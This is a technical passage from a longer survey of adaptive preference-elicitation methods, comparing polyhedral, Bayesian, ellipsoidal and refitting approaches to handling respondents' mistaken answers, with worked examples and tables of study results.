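In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tried the same method on people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants imagined working at a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each of the 25 policies had 16 features, such as the number of life-years saved and the survival rates of different age groups.

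Each participant answered ten queries designed by the method and ten random ones. About half saw the random queries first, and three short puzzles separated the two sets. The computer then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and participants said which they preferred.

After removing careless or automated responses, Johnston and colleagues had 193 participants, of whom 155 expressed a preference in the final comparison. Of these, 94 preferred the policy based on the designed queries and 61 preferred the other. The researchers found that this difference of 21 percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance.

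The experiment provides good evidence for the method's choice of queries but little evidence about its tolerance of mistakes, because the researchers used the same budget for both sets of answers. Researchers could test the budget by giving people the same queries and comparing recommendations made with and without it.

Mistakes were probably common. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire, which is less than 19 seconds for each of the 21 comparisons, even before subtracting the time spent on the puzzles. Johnston and colleagues could not check σ because they did not know anyone's true utility. They set it at 0.1, higher than in the earlier tests, and accepted that this might make the recommendations too cautious.

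### The cost of allowing mistakes

Allowing up to a fixed number of mistakes can split the region into pieces, as it did in the example. Each permitted combination of reversed answers gives its own polyhedron, although many are empty. With 12 answers and at most two mistakes, there is one combination with no reversals, 12 with one and 66 with two, which makes 79. With 20 answers and at most three mistakes, there are 1,351 combinations.

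A region in pieces is awkward to summarise. Its centre can fall in a gap, at a value the answers have ruled out. A hill-climbing algorithm can find the best point in one piece and miss a better point in another. The diameter also becomes less informative. After five answers in the example, the diameter is 0.5625, but the remaining values have a total length of 0.4625 because of the gap.

Allowing for mistakes also slows the narrowing of the region. Without mistakes, each set of partworths can produce only one of the 4,096 possible sequences of answers to 12 queries. If the respondent can make at most two mistakes, the same partworths can produce 79 sequences. Averaged over all the sequences, the remaining region is then 79/4,096 of its original volume, or about 1.9 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for error-free answers. No choice of queries can lower this average. To bring it down to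 1/4,096, the researcher would need 20 queries instead of 12.

The limit also has to be large enough. At the error rates of about 8 and 15 percent implied by the consistency figures that Chen and Liu cite, the chance that the truth is still in the region after 12 answers is:

| Mistakes allowed | Combinations of reversals | Respondent repeats 85 percent of choices | Respondent repeats 75 percent of choices |
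| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 36 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 | 13 | 74 percent | 46 percent |
| 2 | 79 | 93 percent | 75 percent |
| 3 | 299 | 99 percent | 91 percent |

Allowing two mistakes is reasonable for the more consistent respondent, but the region would exclude the true parameters for a quarter of people like the less consistent one. Allowing three would keep the true parameters in the region for most of them, but the average region would be almost four times as large.

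A researcher who limits the total violation faces the same trade-off. The region stays in one piece and is easier to compute with, but the researcher has to guess how large the shocks are on the same scale as the utilities. Limiting the number of mistakes requires only an error rate, which the researcher can estimate by repeating some queries.

Neither limit protects much against a misunderstanding that affects many answers. The respondent with w = 0.30 who misreads the second attribute answers as if w were 0.46. If each query halves the remaining range, four of the first seven answers are wrong, with a total violation of about 0.53. An allowance large enough to keep the true w in the region would leave the researcher with little information about any respondent.

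## Can answers be treated as evidence instead of constraints?

A feasible region treats each set of partworths as either possible or impossible, even if it allows for a few wrong answers. Bayesian methods instead give every set a probability. An answer lowers the probability of the sets it contradicts, but later answers can raise it again.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(v | answer) ∝ P(answer | v) × P(v)

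Here P(v) is the prior, the probability of the partworths v before the answer. P(answer | v) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those partworths would give this answer. The computer multiplies the two for every v, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next query.

Toubia and colleagues (2007) showed that the polyhedral method is a special case of this rule. Its prior is uniform over the starting polyhedron, and its likelihood is 1 for partworths that fit the answer and 0 for those that don't. A wrong answer therefore gives the true partworths a probability of zero, which no later answer can raise. If the likelihood of a wrong answer is 0.2 instead, the true partworths lose probability, but later answers can raise it again.

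### The example with a 20 percent error rate

Suppose the respondent with w = 0.30 wrongly accepts the trade at t = 0.5 and answers every later query correctly. The researcher starts with a uniform prior, assumes that 20 percent of answers are wrong, and places each query at the median of the posterior, where w is equally likely to be on either side.

| Query | Cut t | Answer given | Probability that w is below 0.5 | Median afterwards |
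| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | Accept (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.688 | Decline | 0.32 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.570 | Decline | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | Decline | 0.80 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.305 | Decline | 0.92 | 0.191 |
| 6 | 0.191 | Accept | 0.88 | 0.262 |
| 7 | 0.262 | Accept | 0.80 | 0.312 |

The fourth query is at 0.488, inside the half that the polyhedral method discarded after the first answer. The respondent refuses, and the probability that w is below 0.5 rises to 80 percent. After seven answers the median is 0.312, close to the true value, whereas the polyhedral method would be converging on 0.5.

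With a constant error rate, the posterior depends only on how many answers each value contradicts. Each contradiction divides a value's probability by four (0.8/0.2). After three answers, values below 0.5 contradict only the first one, values between 0.5 and 0.570 contradict none, and values above 0.688 contradict two. The values between 0.5 and 0.570 are individually the most likely, but their total probability is only 29 percent because the interval is so short.

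Treating answers as evidence slows learning. When 20 percent of answers are wrong, a balanced query provides 0.28 bits of information instead of one bit, so the researcher needs between three and four answers to learn as much as from one perfectly reliable answer.

Decisions can also account for the remaining uncertainty. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, replace maximum regret with expected regret, which is the loss from recommending one option when another might be better, averaged over the posterior. They ask the respondent to compare the current recommendation with its strongest alternative, and stop when the expected regret falls below a chosen fraction of its starting value.

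After the first answer in the earlier example, the polyhedral method treated option P (utility w) as certainly better than option Q (utility 0.7(1 − w)). P also comes out ahead in the Bayesian calculation at that point, but its expected regret is 0.058, which is a reason to keep asking questions. After four answers, the expected regret is 0.24 for P and 0.07 for Q, so the recommendation switches to Q, the better option for this respondent.

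### Mixtures of polyhedra

With many partworths, the computer can't list every possible value and its probability, so Toubia and colleagues (2007) represent the posterior as a weighted mixture of polyhedra, which keeps the calculation geometric.

They assume that the respondent picks the best of J profiles with probability α′, and each of the others with probability (1 − α′)/(J − 1). Suppose that J = 4 and α′ = 0.7, so each of the three wrong profiles has a 10 percent chance. If the query divides the starting polyhedron evenly, the posterior after one answer is a mixture of

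- the polyhedron that fits the answer, with weight α
- the whole starting polyhedron, with weight 1 − α

where α = (Jα′ − 1)/(J − 1), which is 0.6 here. This is equivalent to assuming that the respondent answers correctly 60 percent of the time and picks at random the other 40 percent. A random pick is right a quarter of the time, which brings the total to 70 percent.

A second answer gives four polyhedra: one that fits both answers (weight 0.36), one that fits only the first (0.24), one that fits only the second (0.24) and the starting polyhedron, which ignores both (0.16). In general, every subset s of the q answers has its own polyhedron, with weight

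α^|s| × (1 − α)^(q − |s|)

where |s| is the number of answers in the subset. The computer drops empty polyhedra and rescales the other weights.

These weights are approximate because they are based on the assumption that every query divides every polyhedron evenly. In the example with one unknown, where α is also 0.6, they give a probability of 0.25 that w is below 0.5 after two answers, compared with the exact value of 0.32. Recovery would therefore be somewhat slower with the approximate weights.

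Choosing the next query requires a centre and a longest axis for the whole mixture. The centre is the weighted average of the polyhedra's analytic centres. The axis is the direction that lines up best with the longest axes of the individual polyhedra, with those of larger weight counting more. Finding this direction is an eigenvector problem similar to factor analysis.

The number of subsets doubles with every answer, reaching 65,536 after 16 answers. Toubia and colleagues save earlier results, start with the polyhedra that have the largest weights, and stop after one second in a live questionnaire or ten seconds in simulations. The approximation therefore gets rougher as the questionnaire gets longer.

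### Better queries or better estimates?

Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents who answered eight queries of four profiles each. The respondents followed the logit model, so their error rate was not constant as the method assumes. The "inaccurate" group had β = 1, which makes them more accurate than the group of the same name in the 2004 simulations. The table gives the root mean square error when hierarchical Bayes estimates the partworths:

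| Respondents | Orthogonal | Customised | Original polyhedral | Probabilistic, uniform prior | Probabilistic, informative prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate, varied | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| Inaccurate, similar | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.595 |
| Accurate, varied | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.487 | 0.448 |
| Accurate, similar | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

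All of these estimates allow for response error, so the differences come from the queries. Adding a model of response error to the original polyhedral queries reduced estimation error by at most 3 percent. Adding an informative prior as well increased the total reduction to up to 11 percent, with the largest gains among accurate respondents. But this prior was a rough version of the distribution used to generate the respondents, which a real researcher would not have.

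The error model mattered more when the researchers used it to interpret the answers. Keeping the original polyhedral queries but replacing the ordinary analytic centre with the centre of the mixture reduced the error by 10 to 19 percent. Hierarchical Bayes still did better in all four groups.

The method needs a value for α′, which the researchers obtained by applying the logit model to average partworths from a pretest. In a separate simulation, accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of assumed values and fell only when the value implied nearly random answers or almost no mistakes.

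The wine study tested the queries on real people. Winemakers wanted to know whether American buyers would accept screw caps, and the researchers recruited 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The wines differed in closure, type, origin, producer and price. Each person answered two sets of queries, usually designed by different methods, so the researchers could compare methods within one person. They compared each person's predicted ranking of six cases of wine with the actual ranking that person gave.

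| Panel | Correlation, probabilistic polyhedral queries | Correlation, customised queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| New Zealand | 0.457 | 0.411 |
| First US panel | 0.373 | 0.385 |
| Second US panel | 0.282 | 0.270 |

Probabilistic polyhedral queries did better in three of the four panels, but the overall difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. In a separate comparison in Australia and New Zealand, the original polyhedral queries did better than an orthogonal design, by a similar margin and with similar uncertainty.

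Both polyhedral methods beat a non-adaptive alternative, so neither result shows that modelling errors improved the queries. A direct comparison exists only because a programming error gave 204 Australians both polyhedral methods. The probabilistic version did better, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. Adding the error model to the analytic centre raised its average correlation from 0.350 to 0.366, which was not a significant increase either. Hierarchical Bayes reached 0.411.

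### Replacing the polyhedron with an ellipsoid

Sauré and Vielma describe the posterior with a single normal distribution, which avoids the growing list of polyhedra. This requires only a mean μ, the current estimate of the partworths, and a covariance matrix Σ, which shows how uncertain each partworth is and how the uncertainties are related. They assume a normal prior and answers that follow the logit model.

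The exact posterior after an answer is not normal. Sauré and Vielma replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, a technique called moment matching. Finding these usually means integrating over every partworth at once, but an answer to a choice between x and y depends only on the utility difference v·(x − y). The researcher's uncertainty about this difference has

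- mean m = μ·(x − y)
- variance s² = (x − y)ᵀ Σ (x − y)

Let Z be the number of standard deviations by which the true difference exceeds m. Before the answer, Z has a standard normal distribution. If the respondent chooses x, the computer multiplies this distribution by the logit probability of choosing x, rescales it, and finds the new mean and variance of Z with one-dimensional integrals. The update is then

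- new mean = μ + Σ(x − y) × E(Z)/s
- new covariance = Σ − (1 − Var(Z)) × Σ(x − y)(x − y)ᵀΣ/s²

Suppose the researcher expects no difference in utility between x and y, with a standard deviation of 2. If the respondent picks x, the expected difference rises to about 1.2 in favor of x, and the standard deviation falls to 1.6. An error-free answer would have reduced the standard deviation to 1.2. A surprising answer moves the estimate further. If the researcher instead expects y to be better by 3, with the same standard deviation of 2, there is a 13 percent chance that the respondent will pick x. If they do, y's expected advantage shrinks to about 0.6.

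The partworths that together hold, say, 90 percent of the probability form an ellipsoid around the mean. Sauré and Vielma call it a credibility ellipsoid and call their approach the ellipsoidal method. Unlike the polyhedral method's feasible region, the ellipsoid can move after an answer to include partworths it previously excluded, because no partworths have zero probability under a normal distribution.

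However, the ellipsoid shrinks after every answer, even one that contradicts all the others, whereas in the example with a constant error rate, conflicting answers could spread the probability out again. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent a respondent whose w is probably either near 0.2 or near 0.55.

### An exact trade-off between balance and direction

The original polyhedral method had no rule for trading off choice balance against a cut across the longest axis. Sauré and Vielma derive one by minimizing the expected size of the next ellipsoid. They prove that this expected size depends on the two profiles only through m and s. A small m means the query is balanced, and a large s means the cut crosses a direction of high uncertainty.

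They also give a simpler, approximate formula, in which a query multiplies the determinant of Σ by

1 / (1 + s²/(2 + 2 cosh m))

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant. Suppose a researcher has four possible queries:

| Expected difference m | Standard deviation s | Determinant multiplied by about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
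| 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.78 |

If no balanced query with s = 4 is available, the unbalanced one with m = 2 is still better than the balanced one with s = 2. At m = 4, the lack of balance outweighs the better direction. The approximate formula overstates the gain from a single answer; the exact factor in the first row is about 0.63. But a version of the method that used the formula to choose queries performed almost identically in Sauré and Vielma's tests.

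The computer still has to find the best pair of profiles. Twelve features that are either present or absent allow 4,096 profiles and more than eight million pairs. Sauré and Vielma write the search as a mixed-integer problem to avoid checking every pair. Each feature of each profile is an unknown equal to 0 or 1, and extra unknowns represent the products of features in the formula for s². They replace the curved function of m and s with flat pieces. A desktop computer from 2012 took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average to choose a query.

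This speed depends on queries having only two profiles. With J profiles, the update requires an integral in J − 1 dimensions, so the method is practical only for small J. The number of extra unknowns also grows with the square of the number of features.

### Ellipsoidal and polyhedral queries compared

Sauré and Vielma simulated four groups of 100 respondents, who answered 16 choices between products with 12 features. Every method started from the same ellipsoid. The researchers also recalculated the estimates afterwards with a slower, more exact Bayesian analysis of each person's answers, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the queries from that of the estimator. The table shows the root mean square error after 16 queries:

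| Respondents | Original polyhedral, analytic centre | Original polyhedral, Bayesian estimate | Probabilistic polyhedral, Bayesian estimate | Ellipsoidal, Bayesian estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate, similar | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Inaccurate, varied | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Accurate, similar | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Accurate, varied | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

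Replacing the analytic centre with a Bayesian estimate reduced the error by about a fifth when respondents had similar preferences, because the prior already contained a lot of information about them, but made little difference when preferences varied. Ellipsoidal queries reduced the error further in every group, by 16 to 23 percent compared with the original polyhedral queries. Probabilistic polyhedral queries were hardly better than the originals.

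Predictions also improved. For inaccurate, varied respondents, Bayesian estimates from ellipsoidal queries predicted 82 percent of new choices, compared with 76 percent from polyhedral queries. The ellipsoidal method's own estimates were almost identical to the more exact ones, so the normal approximation worked well here. The method's one weak point was predicting market shares, where its own estimates were not generally better than those of the other methods.

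These respondents suited the ellipsoidal method because their partworths came from the normal distribution it used as its prior and their errors followed the logit model it assumed. Sauré and Vielma also tested an incorrect prior by moving the true population mean away from the assumed one by as much as a typical respondent differs from the mean. After 16 queries, the ellipsoidal method's own estimates still predicted 86 percent of new choices, compared with 80 percent for both polyhedral methods. With hierarchical Bayes estimates, the ellipsoidal method took longer to gain this advantage. After four queries, it predicted 79 percent of choices, compared with 83 percent for the probabilistic polyhedral method.

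Sauré and Vielma acknowledge that researchers may lack a usable prior and might need a pretest to get one. They also note that the normal approximation may be poor if respondents make no errors. In that case the polyhedral update is exact, and the true posterior has sharp edges that a normal distribution cannot reproduce.

### Time and risk preferences

Bayes' rule requires only the probability of an answer under each possible set of parameters, so the answer does not have to produce a linear inequality. This helps with cumulative prospect theory, where some cuts are curved.

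*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) presents a method that chooses queries adaptively to estimate the parameters of cumulative prospect theory and of models of how people discount delayed payments. The method allows for response error and uses information about how the parameters vary between people. It chooses the query that is most informative at the current estimate, which avoids averaging over the whole distribution. The risk version consists of 16 choices between two options, according to UBC Sauder's guide, which has the same title as the paper.

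*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a similar procedure that updates a prior after each answer. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. Both approaches require the researcher to choose a formula for the respondent's preferences in advance, whereas the modified polyhedral method estimates the shape of the utility curve from the answers.

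### Planning several queries ahead

Most of these methods choose each query as if it were the last. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) plan the rest of the questionnaire before choosing the next query. They describe each attribute's utility curve with straight segments and start with a uniform prior over the utility increments, which are non-negative and sum to one.

Planning requires calculating a posterior for many hypothetical answers, so each calculation has to be fast. Wang and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, in this case the Dirichlet distributions. These cover sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Each update takes less than a second.

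The computer then uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from the Go program AlphaGo, to explore possible sequences of queries. It repeats four steps:

1. Follow the most promising sequence found so far, while sometimes trying less explored ones.
2. Add a new query to the end of that sequence.
3. Fill the remaining places with random queries, predict the answers, and calculate how much the whole sequence would reduce the variance of the posterior.
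4. Use the result to update the score of every query along the way.

After 300 repetitions, the respondent sees the first query with the best average score. Wang and colleagues compared this method with six other ways of choosing queries, including two that looked two queries ahead, on problems with 6 to 10 options and 2 to 5 criteria. Their method left the least uncertainty on average, and its lead generally grew as the number of queries rose from two to eight.

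The comparison measured how concentrated the posterior was, not how close it was to the simulated person's true preferences, and a narrow posterior can be centered far from them. The planning step also predicts answers as if the respondent made no errors, although the updates allow for errors.

A separate experiment measured accuracy, using fixed sets of 20 to 80 comparisons instead of planned queries. Wang and colleagues reversed some of the answers and compared their estimates with a method that samples uniformly from the feasible polyhedron. When the answers contradicted one another, that method dropped inequalities until some values fitted. The table shows how strongly each method supported the true order of a pair of options, averaged over eight real data sets, where 1 is perfect:

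| Share of answers reversed | Bayesian | Polyhedron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.923 | 0.928 |
| 10 percent | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| 20 percent | 0.903 | 0.890 |
| 30 percent | 0.888 | 0.863 |

With error-free answers, the polyhedral method did slightly better than the Bayesian method in seven of the eight data sets. When 10 percent of the answers were wrong, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead in all eight, and its lead grew with the error rate.

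The Bayesian model's high assumed error rate may partly explain the result with error-free answers. The model uses the logit formula with utilities between 0 and 1 and has no separate setting for the respondent's accuracy. Even when one option has a utility of 1 and the other 0, the probability of choosing the better option is only 73 percent.

The experiment probably understates the danger of wrong answers in an adaptive questionnaire. Wang and colleagues reversed the answers to the closest comparisons, where a mistake does the least damage. They also fixed the comparisons in advance, which allowed contradictions to reveal wrong answers. This isn't possible in the adaptive polyhedral method.

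### When the prior or the error model is wrong

How quickly a Bayesian method recovers from a mistake depends on the error rate it assumes. In the example with w = 0.30, the fourth query is back below 0.5 if the assumed rate is 20 percent. At 5 percent, the queries don't return below 0.5 until the sixth, after four correct answers following the mistake. At zero, they never do. But if the assumed rate is too high, the method learns little from each answer. At 40 percent, a balanced query provides only 0.03 bits.

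The type of error matters as much as the rate. Suppose a respondent with partworths of 6 and 14 accepts the first trade by clicking the wrong button. Under a constant error rate of 20 percent, this answer makes w = 0.30 four times less likely relative to w = 0.70. Under the logit model with partworths on this scale, it makes w = 0.30 about 55 times less likely, because the model gives such a clear mistake a very low probability. The logit model suits respondents who struggle with close choices, but a careless click on an easy choice can badly distort its estimates. A model could include both kinds of error by adding a small constant chance of a random answer to the logit probabilities.

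A uniform prior is not necessarily neutral. If weights are uniform over non-negative values that sum to one, the chance that a particular attribute has more than half of the total weight is 25 percent with three attributes, but only 0.2 percent with ten. A researcher who uses this prior with ten attributes therefore assumes that hardly anyone cares mainly about price. A short questionnaire may not provide enough answers to overcome that assumption.

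A prior can permanently exclude the true partworths, just as a wrong cut can. If the researcher assumes that a partworth cannot be negative and gives negative values zero probability, no answer can raise that probability, even if the model allows for response error.

### Repeated mistakes and changing preferences

All of these updates assume that mistakes are independent of one another, given the respondent's partworths. Suppose the respondent accepts the trade at 0.5 three times in a row. With a 20 percent error rate, the probability that w is below 0.5 falls from 20 percent after the first acceptance to 1.5 percent after the third. But if the respondent remembered their first answer and repeated it, the second and third acceptances add no information, and the probability should still be 20 percent.

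Misunderstandings are harder to deal with. The researcher could model a misreading as another unknown. But the earlier respondent who misreads the second attribute gives the same answers as someone with w = 0.46 who reads everything correctly, so only the prior could distinguish them.

Preferences that change during the questionnaire cause a different problem. Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the answers come in, so an early answer counts as much as a recent one. Suppose a respondent with w = 0.6 truthfully accepts the trade at 0.5 three times, then reconsiders and settles on w = 0.30. Three truthful refusals at 0.5 would only bring the probability that w is above 0.5 back to 50 percent. Wang and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed and leave changing preferences to future work.

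A researcher who expects preferences to change could assume a higher error rate for older answers, so that those answers gradually lose influence. If preferences did not change, this would discard good information. The researcher could also model w as drifting a little between queries, but would then have to guess how fast people change their minds.

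## Can the estimate be refitted to all the answers each time?

A researcher can also store every answer and, after each new one, look for the single set of partworths that best fits them all. This takes less computation than calculating a full posterior, and no answer permanently rules anything out. The best-fitting partworths may contradict some of the answers, and which answers they contradict may change after each refit.

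### Misfit and penalty

Many of these methods choose the partworths v that minimise

misfit of answer 1 + … + misfit of answer n + λ × (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)

The misfit of an answer depends on d, the utility advantage that v gives the chosen profile over the rejected one. Three common formulas are:

| Misfit | Formula | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | (1 − d)² | Pulls every advantage towards 1 |
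| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | Stops pulling once the advantage reaches 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−d)) | Pulls less and less as the advantage grows |

The hinge formula is a slack variable with a safety margin, and the logistic formula comes from the logit model. The last term penalizes extreme partworths, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ.

The squared misfit is the easiest to follow by hand. Take the respondent with w = 0.30 who wrongly accepts the trade at 0.5. Suppose the researcher treats every acceptance as a sign that w is 0.3 above the cut and every refusal as a sign that it is 0.3 below. The penalty pulls w towards 0.5 with the strength of one answer. The best-fitting w is then the average of 0.5 and all the values the answers point to. If each query cuts at the latest estimate, the questionnaire goes like this:

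| Query | Cut t | Answer | Value it points to | Estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | Accept (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | Decline | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.55 | Decline | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.475 | Decline | 0.175 | 0.415 |
| 5 | 0.415 | Decline | 0.115 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.365 | Decline | 0.065 | 0.322 |
| 7 | 0.322 | Decline | 0.022 | 0.285 |

By the fourth query the cut is back below 0.5, in the region the polyhedral method would have permanently ruled out. The wrong answer is still in the average, but its share shrinks as more answers come in. Changing only the first answer to a refusal would move the estimate by 0.3 after one answer, 0.075 after seven and 0.02 after 29.

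The squared misfit can move the estimate in the wrong direction even when the estimate correctly predicted the new answer. If the respondent now declines a trade at 0.9, that answer points to 0.6 and raises the estimate from 0.285 to 0.32, although 0.285 already predicted the refusal. The hinge and logistic formulas don't have this problem.

The refitted estimate depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty weight λ is close to zero, a hinge or logistic fit will satisfy every answer whenever some partworths can, because it can scale the partworths up until the misfit almost disappears. The polyhedral method's queries always leave some partworths that fit every answer, so refitting with a negligible penalty would give an estimate inside the same wrong region. The estimate can leave that region only if large partworths are penalized enough that contradicting one answer lowers the total of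 misfit and penalty.

### Support vector methods

The hinge misfit comes from the support vector machine, a technique for sorting items into two classes. In 2005, Evgeniou and colleagues adapted it to conjoint analysis to estimate partworths reliably from error-prone choices. They did not address how to choose the queries.

A refit produces one set of partworths with no region or distribution around it, so an adaptive questionnaire needs another measure of what is still uncertain. Abernethy and colleagues used the curvature of the function being minimised. If the function curves sharply in some direction, small changes to the partworths in that direction make the fit much worse, so the answers have already determined them well there. Very different partworths fit almost equally well along a direction in which the function is nearly flat. The next query therefore compares two profiles that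 differ along the flattest direction, among those in which the current estimate makes the profiles equally attractive. This direction serves the same purpose as the longest axis in the polyhedral method, but a wrong answer doesn't create a boundary that restricts later queries.

Huang and Luo (2015) write in *Consumer Preference Elicitation of Complex Products using Fuzzy Support Vector Machine* that earlier adaptive methods either ignored response errors or assumed the same likelihood of error for every person and every query. Their own method estimates how doubtful each answer is as the questionnaire proceeds, then multiplies the answer's misfit by a weight so that a more doubtful answer has less influence on the partworths. Like the polyhedral method, it chooses the next query to split the remaining possibilities roughly in half, but it bases that choice on the weighted estimate.

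Deciding which answers to doubt is difficult. If the first answer is wrong, the correct answers that follow will seem inconsistent with the estimate. A rule that gave less weight to answers that disagreed with the current estimate would therefore favor the wrong answer over the correct ones.

Huang and Luo also try to prevent early mistakes. Respondents begin by configuring the product they would be most likely to buy, and the computer forms a first estimate from earlier respondents who configured similar products. They can then list features they must have or would never accept. Next they say whether they would consider various products, and then they choose between competing ones. Huang and Luo conjecture that putting the easier tasks first makes early errors less likely. If someone rejects a feature that was in the product they configured, the software asks them to check.

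The method was tested on digital cameras with more than 30 attribute levels and tablet computers with more than 70. It predicted held-back choices better than standard and adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis, and better than asking people to rate features directly. Its computing time depends mainly on the number of answers, which helps with complicated products. But the method differs from its rivals in its starting estimate and question types as well as its weights, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of giving some answers less weight.

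### Fitting a utility function for money

Chen and Liu apply refitting to choices between lotteries. They look for the utility function u and the error scale σ that make the observed choices most probable, a technique called maximum likelihood. They use the logit model with expected utilities, so the probability of choosing lottery W over lottery Y is

1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / σ))

where E[u(W)] is the expected utility of W. A larger σ means more errors.

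Suppose the outcomes are 0, 50 and 100, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Someone repeatedly chooses between a sure 50 and a gamble between 100 and 0. They take the sure 50 in 8 out of 10 choices when the chance of 100 is 60 percent, and in 3 out of 10 when it is 80 percent. The model matches both frequencies exactly if u(50) is about 0.72 and σ is about 0.09. Five of the 20 answers contradict this utility function. They make it possible to estimate σ, but a method that allowed no contradictions could not use them.

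In *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024), the same two researchers had kept only the utility functions that agreed with every choice, then picked a pessimistic, optimistic or neutral one.

The new method still imposes hard constraints, but on the shape of the curve, not on the answers. Utility never falls as money increases, the curve never gets steeper, and its slope never exceeds a limit L. The likelihood depends only on the utilities of amounts that appear in the lotteries, so Chen and Liu can make each of those amounts a breakpoint without worsening the fit.

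The calculation has one obstacle. The formula divides one unknown, u, by another, σ, so a search over both could get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Chen and Liu replace the unknowns with

- aⱼ = u(yⱼ)/σ, the rescaled utility of each breakpoint yⱼ
- γ = 1/σ, the respondent's consistency

The logarithm of the likelihood is concave in the new unknowns, and the shape constraints remain linear. For example, the slope limit becomes "the first slope of the rescaled curve is at most L × γ". Standard software can therefore find the best solution. Dividing each aⱼ by γ then recovers the utilities.

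At one extreme, no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, and the best fit has γ = 0, which means that the answers look random. At the other, some permitted function agrees with every answer, and the likelihood keeps rising as σ shrinks, so Chen and Liu set an upper limit c on γ. Some permitted function always agrees with every answer to polyhedral queries, because the region is never empty. Maximum likelihood would therefore put γ at its limit, implying high consistency, even for someone who answered by tossing a coin. To estimate how often someone errs, the researcher has to ask queries whose answers can conflict.

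### How many answers does the fit need?

Chen and Liu prove a limit on the error for a finite number of queries. With N breakpoints and K queries, the distance between the estimated and true rescaled utilities is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(2 / (ω√m)) × √((N − 1 + 2√((N − 1) log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) / K)

where ω = 1/(2 + 2e^(2c)). The number m measures how well the queries cover the directions in which the curve could vary. It is zero if they leave any direction untested, and repeating old queries cannot fix that. Otherwise, four times as many queries halve the limit.

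The whole curve also has error between its breakpoints. Reducing that error takes more breakpoints, and the number of queries has to grow faster than the number of breakpoints. Chen and Liu suggest rounds in which the respondent answers one query for each unknown, in directions as close to perpendicular as possible, plus one that introduces a new amount. If the first round has three breakpoints, the tenth has 12, and the respondent has answered 75 queries after ten rounds.

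The coverage measure m depends on the lotteries, not the answers, so an early wrong answer cannot misdirect queries designed to increase m. But a researcher who designs queries this way gives up the chance to concentrate on the most plausible utility functions.

The limit is useful for showing how the error shrinks, but not for its numerical value, because Chen and Liu set c = 100 in their experiments, which makes 1/ω larger than 10⁸⁰.

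Those experiments used a simulated respondent with σ = 10, who chose almost at random. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so even given a choice between the best and worst possible outcomes, this respondent would pick the better one only 52.5 percent of the time. The errors fell as the number of queries grew, and they fell faster when the fit included the constraints that the curve rises and never gets steeper. The slope limit made little difference because it was too loose.

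Another experiment had 200 breakpoints and compared queries that covered every direction with queries that didn't:

| Queries | Total error, some directions untested | Total error, all directions covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 5.48 | 4.57 |
| 500 | 4.09 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.57 | 1.62 |

Better coverage saved about 400 of the 1,000 queries. But the true rescaled utilities were at most 0.1 each, so assuming that every answer was random would have given a total error of at most 1.41. The experiment supports the advice about coverage but is little guide to how well the method would work for a person who answers 20 or 30 queries with reasonable care.

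Chen and Liu also show that the investment portfolio with the highest expected utility under the fitted curve remains the best choice when they take response error into account. In their model, the error shifts the utility threshold by the same amount for every portfolio, so it cannot change the portfolios' ranking. But Chen and Liu treat the fitted utilities at the breakpoints as correct, so the recommended portfolio can still be wrong if wrong answers have distorted those utilities.

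### Refitting compared with small corrections

Sometimes there are too many options to list, such as all the delivery routes through a set of cities. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) learns a person's weights from pairs of such options, then uses an optimiser to build the best one. It fits the logit model by maximum likelihood. Each refit starts again from the initial weights and makes only four passes through the answers, which limits how extreme the weights can become even though there is no separate penalty.

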